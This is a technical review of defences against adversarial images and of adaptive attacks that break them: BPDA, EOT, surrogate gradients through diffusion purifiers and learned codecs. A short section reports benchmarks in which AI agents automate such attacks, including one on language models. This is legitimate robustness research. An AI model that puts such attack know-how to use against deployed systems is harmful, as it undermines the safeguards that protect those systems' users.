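ComDefend adds 8 to 10 points of accuracy under attack and loses 4 on clean images. BaRT adds up to 20 points, but with ten transformations it loses 44 points on clean images and does worse under attack than with four. The clean and attacked columns are only roughly comparable. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the undefended network scores 98.6%, higher than its accuracy on the whole clean test set, so the attacked images must be easier than average. The high score also reflects how badly minimum-change perturbations transfer, because an image only just across the substitute's boundary is usually on the correct side of the target network's boundary.

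The amount of training data the attacker has matters as much as the defence. When the attacker had 1% of the training images, the momentum attack left ComDefend with 90% accuracy and the undefended network with 79%. Testing only with so little data would make even the undefended network look robust.

BaRT did better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With up to six transformations, it kept 42% accuracy under the momentum attack, compared with 11% for the undefended network and 19% for ComDefend, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 15 points. On each set of images, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points under every attack. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that a defence needs both white-box and adaptive black-box tests.

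Ferrari and colleagues did not run a transfer attack, although randomness should interfere with it far less than with a query attack. The attacker needs the defended system only to label training images, and a few wrong labels among hundreds of thousands have little effect. Training a substitute takes much more computation for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. But Ferrari and colleagues protect standard classifiers without retraining them, so an attacker could start with a similar public network and add a JPEG step and a restorer.

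### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is hiding its gradients. In each, an attack that should be stronger does no better than a weaker one, or an attack that should be certain to succeed fails. They caution that the list may miss some cases. Ferrari and colleagues' published figures allow a partial check, but only a new attack could give a definite answer.

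| Warning sign | Published result for (Compress and Restore)^N | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | No one-step attack | Untested |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | At 8/255, NAttack leaves 97.2% and BPDA 86.5% | No |
| An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed | DeepFool leaves 88.8%; other budgets stop at 16/255 | Possibly |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No random sampling | Untested |
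| A larger budget does not help the attack | Doubling the budget lowers accuracy under BPDA from 86.5% to 60.1% | No |

The second result counts in the defence's favour. Athalye and colleagues found that a transfer attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, whereas its inventors' white-box attack had left it at 80%. Neither black-box attack on (Compress and Restore)^N lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did. However, both depend on comparing noisy scores, so they may have been too weak to do so. Doubling NAttack's budget lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, which suggests that the attack found little useful direction at either budget.

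The third sign can have causes other than a hidden gradient. DeepFool has no fixed budget, but it stops just across a class boundary, so the 88.8% may reflect that stopping rule. A better check would run PGD with increasingly large budgets. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing, about 0.1% on a set with one image for each of 1,000 classes. If accuracy stays higher, the attack is not working properly. Tramèr and colleagues used this reasoning against a defence built on generative models, because its inventors' attacks had not reduced accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 even with a budget of 25/255.

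The same defence shows why random sampling is worth trying. Tramèr and colleagues submitted randomly perturbed digits several thousand times, and accuracy fell below 50%. They then found that the defence misclassified even unperturbed digits 5–10% of the time because its scores varied so much. An evaluator of (Compress and Restore)^N would need to run clean and randomly perturbed images equally often to tell real adversarial examples from the defence's ordinary mistakes.

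Two other results, neither on the list, also suggest hidden gradients. Averaging over ten draws made the white-box attack weaker instead of stronger. Most of the measured robustness also disappeared when Ferrari and colleagues fixed the quality factor, even though the image still went through three rounds of compression and restoration. If those rounds removed the perturbation, fixing the quality factor should have mattered much less.

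Ferrari and colleagues describe their method as "embracing the idea of gradient obfuscation", so its gradients are expected to be hard to use. Its robustness depends on whether adversarial examples remain within the budget for a better attack to find. Judging by the published figures, they probably do for many more images than BPDA found them for, but the figures are not enough to determine how many.

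### How a similar defence fell

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a more recent defence, shows how far accuracy can drop when an evaluation handles randomness properly. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them into a network together. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers then score each class. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores so that no layer or class dominates, then combines them. In the released code, it does this by taking the third-highest score for each class.

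The defence had done well against AutoAttack, and its gradients also seemed meaningful. When its developers started from a blank image and altered it to raise the score for "cat", cat-like features appeared, as often happens with robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) began by plotting the loss around individual images. With the randomness on, the surface was covered in sharp spikes. Fixing the random settings made it much smoother, and averaging over many draws smoothed it partly.

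They also tested the attack instead of the defence. The evaluator replaces the classifier's last layer with one trained so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should then succeed every time. The original evaluation's attack succeeded on only 60% of images, so it was too weak to support the claimed robustness.

The next table shows how accuracy on 100 test images fell as Zhang and colleagues improved their attack, which had a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10, but divided into 100 classes.

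| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues' largest single improvement to their attack on CIFAR-10 came from transferring adversarial images from a nearly identical model. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, built adversarial images for that version, and submitted them to the full defence. CrossMax had made the gradient less useful to attackers without removing the adversarial examples. With a second PGD-based attack, they found that too few draws per step made the attack much weaker, but that going beyond 100 brought no consistent improvement.

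A published attack needs the same scrutiny as a published defence. Zhang and colleagues' first version chained several attack stages and measured the budget for each stage from the previous stage's output, so the final perturbations were up to ten times as large as allowed. The defence's inventor found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the adversarial images, and a separate program checks the size of the perturbations and runs the images through the original defence.

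### What an adequate test would include

An attacker could use the same approach against (Compress and Restore)^N, though Ferrari and colleagues did not report such an attack. BPDA already works well against a nearly identical system with the quality fixed at 40. An attacker could build images for the fixed version, push them well past the class boundary, and submit them to the random one. If the images also fooled the random version, it would be much less robust than it appears.

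A direct attack needs enough draws for its results to stabilise. Ferrari and colleagues used ten per step and did not report results for any other number. An evaluator should repeat the attack with 30, 100 and perhaps 300 draws until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy rises with more draws, the attack is probably combining them badly, and averaging the class scores instead of the separate losses might fix this.

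The attacker does not have to leave the choice of restorers to chance. If every quality factor is equally likely, the 27 possible sequences of restorers have these approximate probabilities:

| Uses of the quality-40 restorer | Number of sequences | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 12 | 1/32 |
| 0 | 8 | 1/64 |

Ten random draws cover at most ten of the 27 sequences, and they miss any particular one of the rarest about 85% of the time. A better attack would draw suitable quality factors at random for every sequence at each step, compute one gradient per sequence, and average the gradients, weighted by the probability of each sequence. The choice of restorer would then add no noise to the average, although the exact quality factors still would. A thousand steps would take 27,000 gradient computations per image, slightly fewer than the 30,000 that Athalye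 and colleagues used against random resizing and padding.

This would also test Ferrari and colleagues' main argument that an attacker cannot estimate an average over several restorers. An attacker can easily follow the average if the 27 gradients mostly agree. If they mostly cancel, few perturbations may work against every sequence, and switching restorers would then provide real protection.

An evaluator should compare exact gradients through all three restorers with gradients through only one or two, since fewer rounds gave a far better gradient for repeated JPEG. The evaluator could also keep the quality factors different in each round but fix them in advance, for example at 27, 52 and 41. Lucas and colleagues recommend making random defences deterministic in this way because it makes errors in an evaluation easier to find. If an attack still fails when the attacker knows the settings,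 randomness cannot be the reason.

Each finished adversarial image should go through the defence many times, with new settings each time. Reporting how often each image succeeds would show both the defence's average accuracy and how much an attacker could gain by retrying.

### Can AI agents do this work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each one needs careful adjustment to its defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests that claim with language models. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must produce adversarial versions of the images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on those versions falls below half its accuracy on clean images.

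The benchmark contains 51 implementations that researchers released with or after their papers, and 24 that Google rewrote as simple exercises for a course. The agent works through four steps: running the defence correctly, making it differentiable, trying FGSM, and extending the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises, 18, but only six of the research implementations.

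| Step completed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Research implementations, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Defence runs correctly | 31 |
| Defence is differentiable | 22 |
| FGSM works | 13 |
| PGD works | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences before it could test their robustness, often because it could not adapt the code. No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. The agent failed at the second step on another nine defences, almost always because the defence contained a non-differentiable part with no obvious replacement. BPDA solves this problem, but the agents handled it poorly. In one case, a model wrapped the non-differentiable part in a custom function whose gradient was the sum of the input pixels. The agent never found the correct remedy when a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way.

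Scores rose quickly in later runs with newer models, where an ensemble of the strongest agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research implementations. Those figures also date from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues used an AI agent to develop new white-box attacks that outperformed all existing methods against language models, although attacks on text do not directly test image defences.

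The 2025 agents' low cost may matter as much as their skill. They cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so researchers could afford to run one on a new defence before publishing it. A successful attack would expose a weak defence early, but a failed attack would be weak evidence that the defence works. The agents often could not get a defence's code into usable form, and when they could, non-differentiable steps and misleading gradients still stopped many of their attacks.

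## Learned codecs and realistic reconstructions

(Compress and Restore)^N pairs a hand-designed compressor with a separately trained restorer. A learned codec trains both halves together, so the decoder learns to repair the damage its own encoder causes. ComDefend did this with small networks in 2018. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026) report in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* that, on many benchmarks, learned codecs now need fewer bits than JPEG, and even than the still-image modes of recent video standards, for the same fidelity. Some learned codecs also add realistic detail, and Räber and colleagues argue that this realism makes a codec hard to attack.

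### From image to code and back

The encoder E is a neural network that turns an image x into an array of numbers y, called the code. The codec rounds these to whole numbers ŷ, and a second network, the decoder G, produces the reconstruction x̂ = G(ŷ). JPEG uses the DCT and its inverse in place of these two networks.

Another network, the entropy model, predicts the probability of each value in the code. A value with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. *Variational image compression with a scale hyperprior* (Ballé, Minnen and colleagues, 2018) improved these predictions by adding a short second code that describes how widely the main code varies in each part of the image. This codec is known as Hyperprior.

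In the notation of Räber and colleagues, training a codec minimises

L = Rate + λ · Distortion − β · Realism

Rate is the average number of bits, and λ and β weight the other two terms. A defence never stores the file, so it can skip the lossless coding. The rate term still matters because the encoder learned which details to discard by training with it.

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which hinders training the encoder just as it hinders an attacker. Ballé and colleagues therefore replace rounding with added random noise between −½ and ½ during training and use real rounding afterwards. Other codecs round during training but treat the slope of the rounding function as 1, as BPDA does when it uses the identity to approximate gradients.

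### What distortion and realism measure

Distortion is the average difference between an original and its reconstruction:

Distortion = E[Δ(x, x̂)]

where Δ compares two images, for example by squared error. Realism compares two distributions instead, that of natural images, p_X, and that of the codec's reconstructions, p_X̂:

Realism = −d(p_X, p_X̂)

The divergence d is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If d is the total variation distance, the best possible observer can tell reconstructions from real photographs with probability ½ + d/2, as Blau and Michaeli (2017) explain in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. At perfect realism, d is zero, so the observer can only guess.

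Suppose a pixel's brightness was either 0 or 100, both equally common, and compression discards which it was. A decoder that minimises squared error outputs 50, a value no original pixel had, and its squared error is 2,500. A decoder that picks 0 or 100 with equal probability reproduces the original distribution, but it is wrong by 100 levels half the time, so its average squared error is 5,000.

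Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is general. Let P(D) be the smallest divergence that any method can reach while keeping average distortion at or below D. P(D) never rises as D grows, and it is convex for the usual divergences. A method at this limit can therefore become more realistic only by becoming less accurate, whichever distortion measure it uses, though a method short of the limit can still improve in both respects. They also showed that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum distortion, as in the example.

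Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, extended the result to codecs by adding the bit rate as a third quantity. At a fixed rate, achieving perfect realism again at most doubles the squared error. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, describe a version of the problem in which an encoder designed only for low distortion can be used for every trade-off between accuracy and realism, with the decoder alone determining the balance.

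Two codecs work this way. MRIC, from *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator* (2022), gives the decoder β as an input, so the same code can produce a smooth, accurate picture or a sharper one with invented detail. In one example, raising β increased the squared error by about 29%. CRDR, which Iwai, Miyazaki and Omachi (2024) introduced in *Controlling Rate, Distortion, and Realism*, adds a second control for the quality level.

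CRDR's encoder receives the quality level but not the realism setting, β. At a given quality, it produces the same code from an image whether realism is low or high, so raising the realism doesn't make the encoder remove more of a perturbation. Any gain in robustness from higher realism must come from how the decoder reconstructs the image and how well the classifier can classify the result.

### Attacks with and without the codec's gradient

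In an April 2025 study, Räber and colleagues compared JPEG at quality 25 with ELIC, which is designed for low distortion, and HiFiC, which uses a discriminator to increase realism. The table shows accuracy on Imagenette after a single pass through each codec. The attack was ten steps of iterative FGSM with a budget of 8/255. ViT is a Vision Transformer, a classifier that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

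| Codec | ResNet-50, no attack | Oblivious | Through the codec | ViT, no attack | Oblivious | Through the codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 4.0% | – | 99.9% | 0.6% | – |
| JPEG | 99.6% | 98.5% | 21.0% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 4.1% |
| ELIC | 98.3% | 98.1% | 29.3% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 19.6% |
| HiFiC | 97.5% | 96.2% | 20.1% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 8.0% |

Oblivious attacks barely reduced accuracy with the learned codecs, but they cut the ViT's accuracy by 43 points with JPEG. Stronger compression probably explains much of that difference, since the two learned codecs used about 0.15 bits per pixel and JPEG used 0.78. When JPEG was set to quality 10, it used 0.48 bits per pixel, and the ViT's accuracy was 92.5% under the same attack and still 99.2% on clean images.

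Once the attacker computed gradients through the codec, accuracy fell below 30% in every case. ELIC did better than HiFiC with both classifiers at nearly the same bit rate, although only HiFiC's training rewarded realism.

### Six codecs under stronger attacks

Räber and colleagues went much further in *Keep It Real*, testing six codecs on ImageNet with perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They tested MRIC and CRDR each at a low and a high realism setting.

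Their white-box PGD used the codec's own gradient, or a smooth approximation for JPEG, and took ten steps by default. They also ran two versions of BPDA, one that used the identity as a stand-in for the codec and took ten steps, and one that used a U-Net and took 100 steps.

A U-Net is a network that shrinks an image to a coarse representation and rebuilds it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Räber and colleagues trained one to imitate each codec by minimising the absolute difference between its output and the codec's. They trained for 20 passes through the experiment's images and added noise to three of every four inputs to make them resemble attacked images.

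The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255.

| Codec | No attack | Oblivious PGD | White-box PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% | – | – |
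| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% | – | – |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Another attack targeted only the codec, to make its output as different as possible from its input. It was weak throughout, leaving high-realism CRDR with 55.7% accuracy, because a codec can distort a picture considerably without changing the classifier's prediction.

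### Hyperprior's missing gradient

Hyperprior's accuracy fell to 48.8% under the oblivious attack and 1.0% under the U-Net attack. White-box PGD alone would have made it look like an almost perfect defence, because accuracy under that attack was 78.8%, slightly above its clean accuracy. The oblivious attack's greater success is a clear sign of obfuscated gradients.

More steps and larger budgets did not help the white-box attack. Accuracy was still 77.8% after 400 steps with a budget of 16/255. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector, accuracy was 76.6%, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attack than a random one.

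They do not say why the gradient failed, but rounding is the likely cause. If the attacked software applied real rounding instead of the noise used in training, PGD had no gradient to follow. That would also explain why the identity approximation worked so much better, since it skips the rounding along with the rest of the codec.

If so, the attacker may not need a U-Net. They could treat only the rounding as the identity, and would then have exact gradients through the encoder and decoder. The U-Net succeeded because Hyperprior compresses lightly, as its high clean accuracy suggests, which makes it easy to imitate. CRDR's output differs more from its input, and the U-Net attack on it was weaker than one using the codec's own gradient, even when the U-Net attack took ten times as many steps.

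### Realism or a better picture?

*Keep It Real* attributes the robustness of the best codecs to realism. Räber and colleagues compare low- and high-realism versions of three designs and find the realistic version more robust each time. For one pair, they use HiFiC as the realistic version of Hyperprior, which is a poor comparison. HiFiC's clean accuracy is 17 points lower, so the two codecs clearly also differ in how much they discard.

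CRDR allows a better test because both settings use the same network. The next table shows results on 5,000 images as the number of white-box PGD steps increased.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
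| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The high-realism setting is better in every row, and with 5,000 images the gap cannot be due to chance. But the ten-step attacks used for most of the paper's comparisons greatly overstate the robustness of both settings. At 8/255, high-realism CRDR loses almost three quarters of its apparent robustness between 10 and 400 steps, and its accuracy is still falling at 400.

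The ten-step figures also make CRDR look stronger relative to adversarial training than it is. *Keep It Real* lists an adversarially trained classifier with 62.4% clean accuracy and 33.2% under PGD at 4/255, close to the 35.9% for high-realism CRDR. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy falls to 19.2%. Extra steps usually reduce an adversarially trained network's accuracy much less.

The two CRDR settings also differ in clean accuracy, which on these images is 46.1% at low realism and 62.0% at high realism. Dividing accuracy after 400 steps by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly after the attack.

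| Budget | Low realism: accuracy | Share of clean accuracy | High realism: accuracy | Share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 19.6% | 42% | 36.9% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 7.7% | 17% | 19.2% | 31% |
| 8/255 | 1.5% | 3% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 16/255 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2% |

At 4/255, the realistic setting reached 19.2% accuracy, 11.5 points above the low-realism setting. If the same share of its correctly classified images had survived the attack as at low realism, it would have reached about 10.3%. By this simple estimate, its higher clean accuracy explains less than 3 of the 11.5 points.

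A codec that makes many images unrecognisable to the classifier probably also leaves many others only just recognisable, so a smaller perturbation can push these across a class boundary. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, describe such an effect with JPEG and two other simple compressors. Their threat model is different because they add the perturbation after compression, when the codec can no longer remove it. On CIFAR-100, FGSM left a ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 8.5% on compressed ones. They attribute the difference to compression moving images closer to class boundaries, though some of it presumably comes from errors that compression causes even without an attack.

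If low-realism CRDR reduces the classifier's margins in this way, it is weak because it produces blurred images that the classifier never learned to handle. Räber and colleagues partly agree. They think realism helps both by keeping images within the distribution the classifier knows and by obscuring the perturbation with invented detail. The second effect seems less likely for these codecs because they are deterministic, so an attacker with the weights can predict and influence the invented detail. In one of the paper's examples, the attack on high-realism CRDR altered the generated texture.

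Retraining the classifier on low-realism reconstructions could help separate the two explanations. If the gap then closed, familiarity would account for it.

The β setting may also not isolate realism. Iwai and colleagues use β to weight two terms in CRDR's training loss, one based on the discriminator's output and the other on LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the original and the reconstruction, so it is a distortion measure under Blau and Michaeli's definition. A decoder that preserves these features may help a classifier whether or not its reconstructions look natural. Räber and colleagues plot robustness against β but do not report how closely the reconstructions match natural images at each setting.

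Comparing codecs with similar clean accuracy further weakens the realism explanation. ELIC, HiFiC and high-realism CRDR all score between 60% and 62% on clean images. Under the most effective attack on each at 4/255, accuracy falls to 16.4% for ELIC, 11.8% for HiFiC and 34.5% for CRDR. HiFiC's training rewards realism and ELIC's does not, yet HiFiC does worse than ELIC at 4/255 and leads it by less than 2 points at 8/255. Something about CRDR and MRIC clearly helps against these attacks, but HiFiC's results suggest that realism alone is not enough.

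The formal definition of realism does not imply robustness either. Blau and Michaeli point out that a decoder that ignored its input and returned random photographs would have perfect realism, but it would be useless for preparing images for a classifier. Realism also describes a codec's output on natural images, so it is weak evidence of how the codec handles images that an attacker has chosen.

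### Does realism hide gradients?

Räber and colleagues considered whether obfuscated gradients might explain the advantage of high realism, and gave several reasons to think they do not. CRDR's accuracy falls close to zero at 16/255, so the attack can find adversarial examples. The attack also works better with the codec's own gradient than with either BPDA stand-in at the smaller budgets.

They also measured how rough the loss surface is around attacked images. Its standard deviation was 0.054 for the bare classifier, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. Both CRDR settings made the surface about six times as rough as it was without a codec, and raising the realism did not make it rougher.

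One result, however, suggests that high realism makes the gradient somewhat less useful to an attacker. Because β is an input to the decoder, an attacker can run the defence at one realism setting and compute the gradient at another. Against high-realism CRDR at 8/255, the gradient at the defence's own β of 5.12 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 24.3%, while the gradient at a β of 0.64 reduced it to 21.2%. A similar change lowered the ViT's accuracy from 17.0% to 13.9%. Against the low-realism setting, the gradient at the defence's own β worked best. The effect is only about 3 points, but Räber and colleagues measured it with ten-step attacks and did not combine the better gradient with 400 steps.

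They took another result as a sign of obfuscated gradients at large budgets. At 16/255, the U-Net attack reduced high-realism CRDR to 8.0%, while an attack using the codec's own gradient reduced it to 13.9%. But the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the other for ten. With 100 steps, the codec's own gradient reduced it to 2.5%, so the original difference reflects the number of steps more than the quality of the gradient.

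The advantage of the high-realism setting is therefore probably not an artefact of bad gradients, but it is small in absolute terms. At the common budget of 8/255, the classifier gets about one image in 15 right with this setting, and a stronger attack would probably lower that further.

### Codecs in front of robust classifiers

Räber and colleagues placed CRDR, at high quality and high realism, in front of 11 leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The codec lowered the accuracy of all 11, both on clean images and under white-box PGD at every budget. If realistic compression removed perturbations, it should have helped these classifiers too.

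| Budget | Range without CRDR | Range with CRDR | Points lost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9–81.5% | 73.5–80.1% | 1.4–2.7 |
| 4/255 | 58.0–70.7% | 52.2–66.8% | 3.9–6.0 |
| 8/255 | 38.8–51.1% | 32.6–46.0% | 5.1–7.8 |
| 16/255 | 14.3–25.1% | 11.6–17.3% | 2.7–7.8 |

Räber and colleagues suggest that compression discards features these classifiers depend on. Alternatively, adversarial training may have fitted the classifiers so closely to clean images and PGD noise that they perform poorly on anything else. Both explanations fit the loss on clean images. The larger losses at 4/255 and 8/255 suggest that the codec also gives the attacker something to exploit.

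Zhou and colleagues found that older restorers turned small changes in their input into larger ones, and learned codecs can do the same. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression*, attacked six codecs using PGD with a budget of about 8 brightness levels, aiming only to spoil the reconstruction. In the worst case, the attack cut the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 62%. That codec normally reaches 35 decibels, so its typical error rose from about 4 brightness levels to more than 50. Training the codec on attacked images limited the cut to 12%, but made it compress ordinary images less efficiently.

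## Diffusion models as restorers

Räber and colleagues left diffusion-based codecs out of their study because these codecs need so much computation, although they produce the most realistic images. Other researchers had already used diffusion models, without a codec, to clean attacked images. A diffusion model is a generative model that is trained to remove random noise. It can turn pure noise into a new picture, or a noisy photograph into a clean one.

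*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, a defence based on the second use. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image to mask the perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an unchanged classifier. The noise corresponds to JPEG compression in (Compress and Restore)^N, and the diffusion model to the restorer.

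### Adding noise and removing it

For an attacked image xₐ, DiffPure first computes

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · n, with α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Here n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each brightness value. The noise schedule β is fixed in advance, and t*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the defence follows it. The image is unchanged at t* = 0 and almost entirely noise at t* = 1.

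Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. Under the usual schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. These models scale brightness to the range −1 to 1, so 0.32 is about 41 brightness levels.

The model then removes the noise in about 100 small steps. In the common version known as DDPM, each step computes

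xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − αₜ) · n̂(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ z

where n̂ is a neural network's estimate of the noise in the current image, z is fresh noise, and σₜ sets how much of it to add. Because of the fresh noise, two runs on the same image give different results.

Noise of 41 levels easily hides a perturbation of 8 at any single pixel, but it hides a coordinated pattern much less well because random changes mostly cancel in a class score. If the score weights all 3,072 brightness values of a CIFAR-10 image equally strongly, a perturbation that follows the sign of every weight shifts the score about ten times as far as the noise typically does. The defence therefore depends on the denoising network treating the pattern as noise rather than as part of the picture.

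### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. The theorem does not establish how close they are at t* = 0.1. A second theorem limits how far the cleaned image x̂ can end up from the original x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ is half the integral of β up to t*. The last two terms grow with the noise level, which reflects the damage that noise does to the picture. The first term is the full size of the perturbation at every noise level, so this bound does not show that the defence removes any of it.

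More noise lowers clean accuracy but raises robust accuracy up to a point. When Nie and colleagues increased t* from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, while accuracy under BPDA with EOT (averaging over random draws) rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. Using a stronger attack, Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that robust accuracy peaked at a noise level equivalent to t* = 0.2, then fell because the noise had destroyed too much of the information needed for classification.

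### Why early tests were weak

DiffPure has no rounding step, so its exact gradient exists, but computing it takes a lot of memory. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every layer, and a hundred passes through a deep network amount to thousands of layers. Most early evaluations of diffusion purifiers avoided the problem by using BPDA with the identity as the stand-in for the purifier. The choice seemed reasonable because, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, BPDA assumes that purification brings an attacked image close to a clean one.

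Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores only the final image, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. It then solves a second equation that retraces the denoising path backwards and computes the gradient along the way. The gradient is exact only if the steps are extremely small, because otherwise the retraced path drifts from the real one. Nie and colleagues checked the gradient's accuracy on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, which is much simpler than a real image.

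DiffPure appeared to outperform adversarial training. On 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, it kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 kept 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

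Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. DiffPure kept 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they took as direct evidence that its robustness did not come from hidden gradients. But Square Attack works badly when a model's outputs are random, as DiffPure's are, so its failure is weak evidence for that claim.

### What better gradients found

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so an attacker can imitate a 100-step defence with, for example, five steps of the same model and backpropagate through those directly. The surrogate uses the defender's own network and approximates the defence much more closely than the identity function does.

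They combined these gradients with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADP and GDMP are other purifiers based on diffusion or closely related models, while DISCO is a different kind of network that predicts clean colour values.

| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the defence or a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
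| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim's own defence | 88.4% | 55.8% |

BPDA had overstated the robustness of every defence by more than 30 points. A BPDA attack may fail only because it approximates the defence's gradient poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) traces the problem to how much each purifier changes an ordinary image. Blurring filters and JPEG barely change a clean image, so the identity function approximates them well. Diffusion purifiers make substantial, structured changes even when there is no attack to remove, so the identity's gradient bears little relation to theirs.

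GDMP shows how badly this can mislead a designer. It guides the denoising towards the input image to preserve the image's content. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with guidance based on two similarity measures, squared error and structural similarity.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
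| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance raises clean accuracy by up to 6 points but removes most of the robustness, probably because pulling the output towards the input also brings back the perturbation. This loss is clear under the better attack, but robustness hardly falls when measured with BPDA.

Measured robustness depended on the choice of attack as well as the gradient. AutoAttack with the surrogate gradients left DiffPure with 63.6% robust accuracy, about 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT, using direct backpropagation where memory allows and a surrogate process otherwise.

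### Exact gradients at constant memory

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, removed the need for a surrogate by trading computing time for memory:

```
run the defence, saving only the image after each step
v = gradient of the loss with respect to the final image
for each step, from the last to the first:
    rerun that step from its saved input, with the same noise
    v = (Jacobian of the step)ᵀ · v
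    free the memory that the step used
```

The attack holds only one step in memory at a time, so it can handle a thousand steps on a single graphics card. Unlike the adjoint method, it uses the images the defence actually produced, so the gradient is exact for that run.

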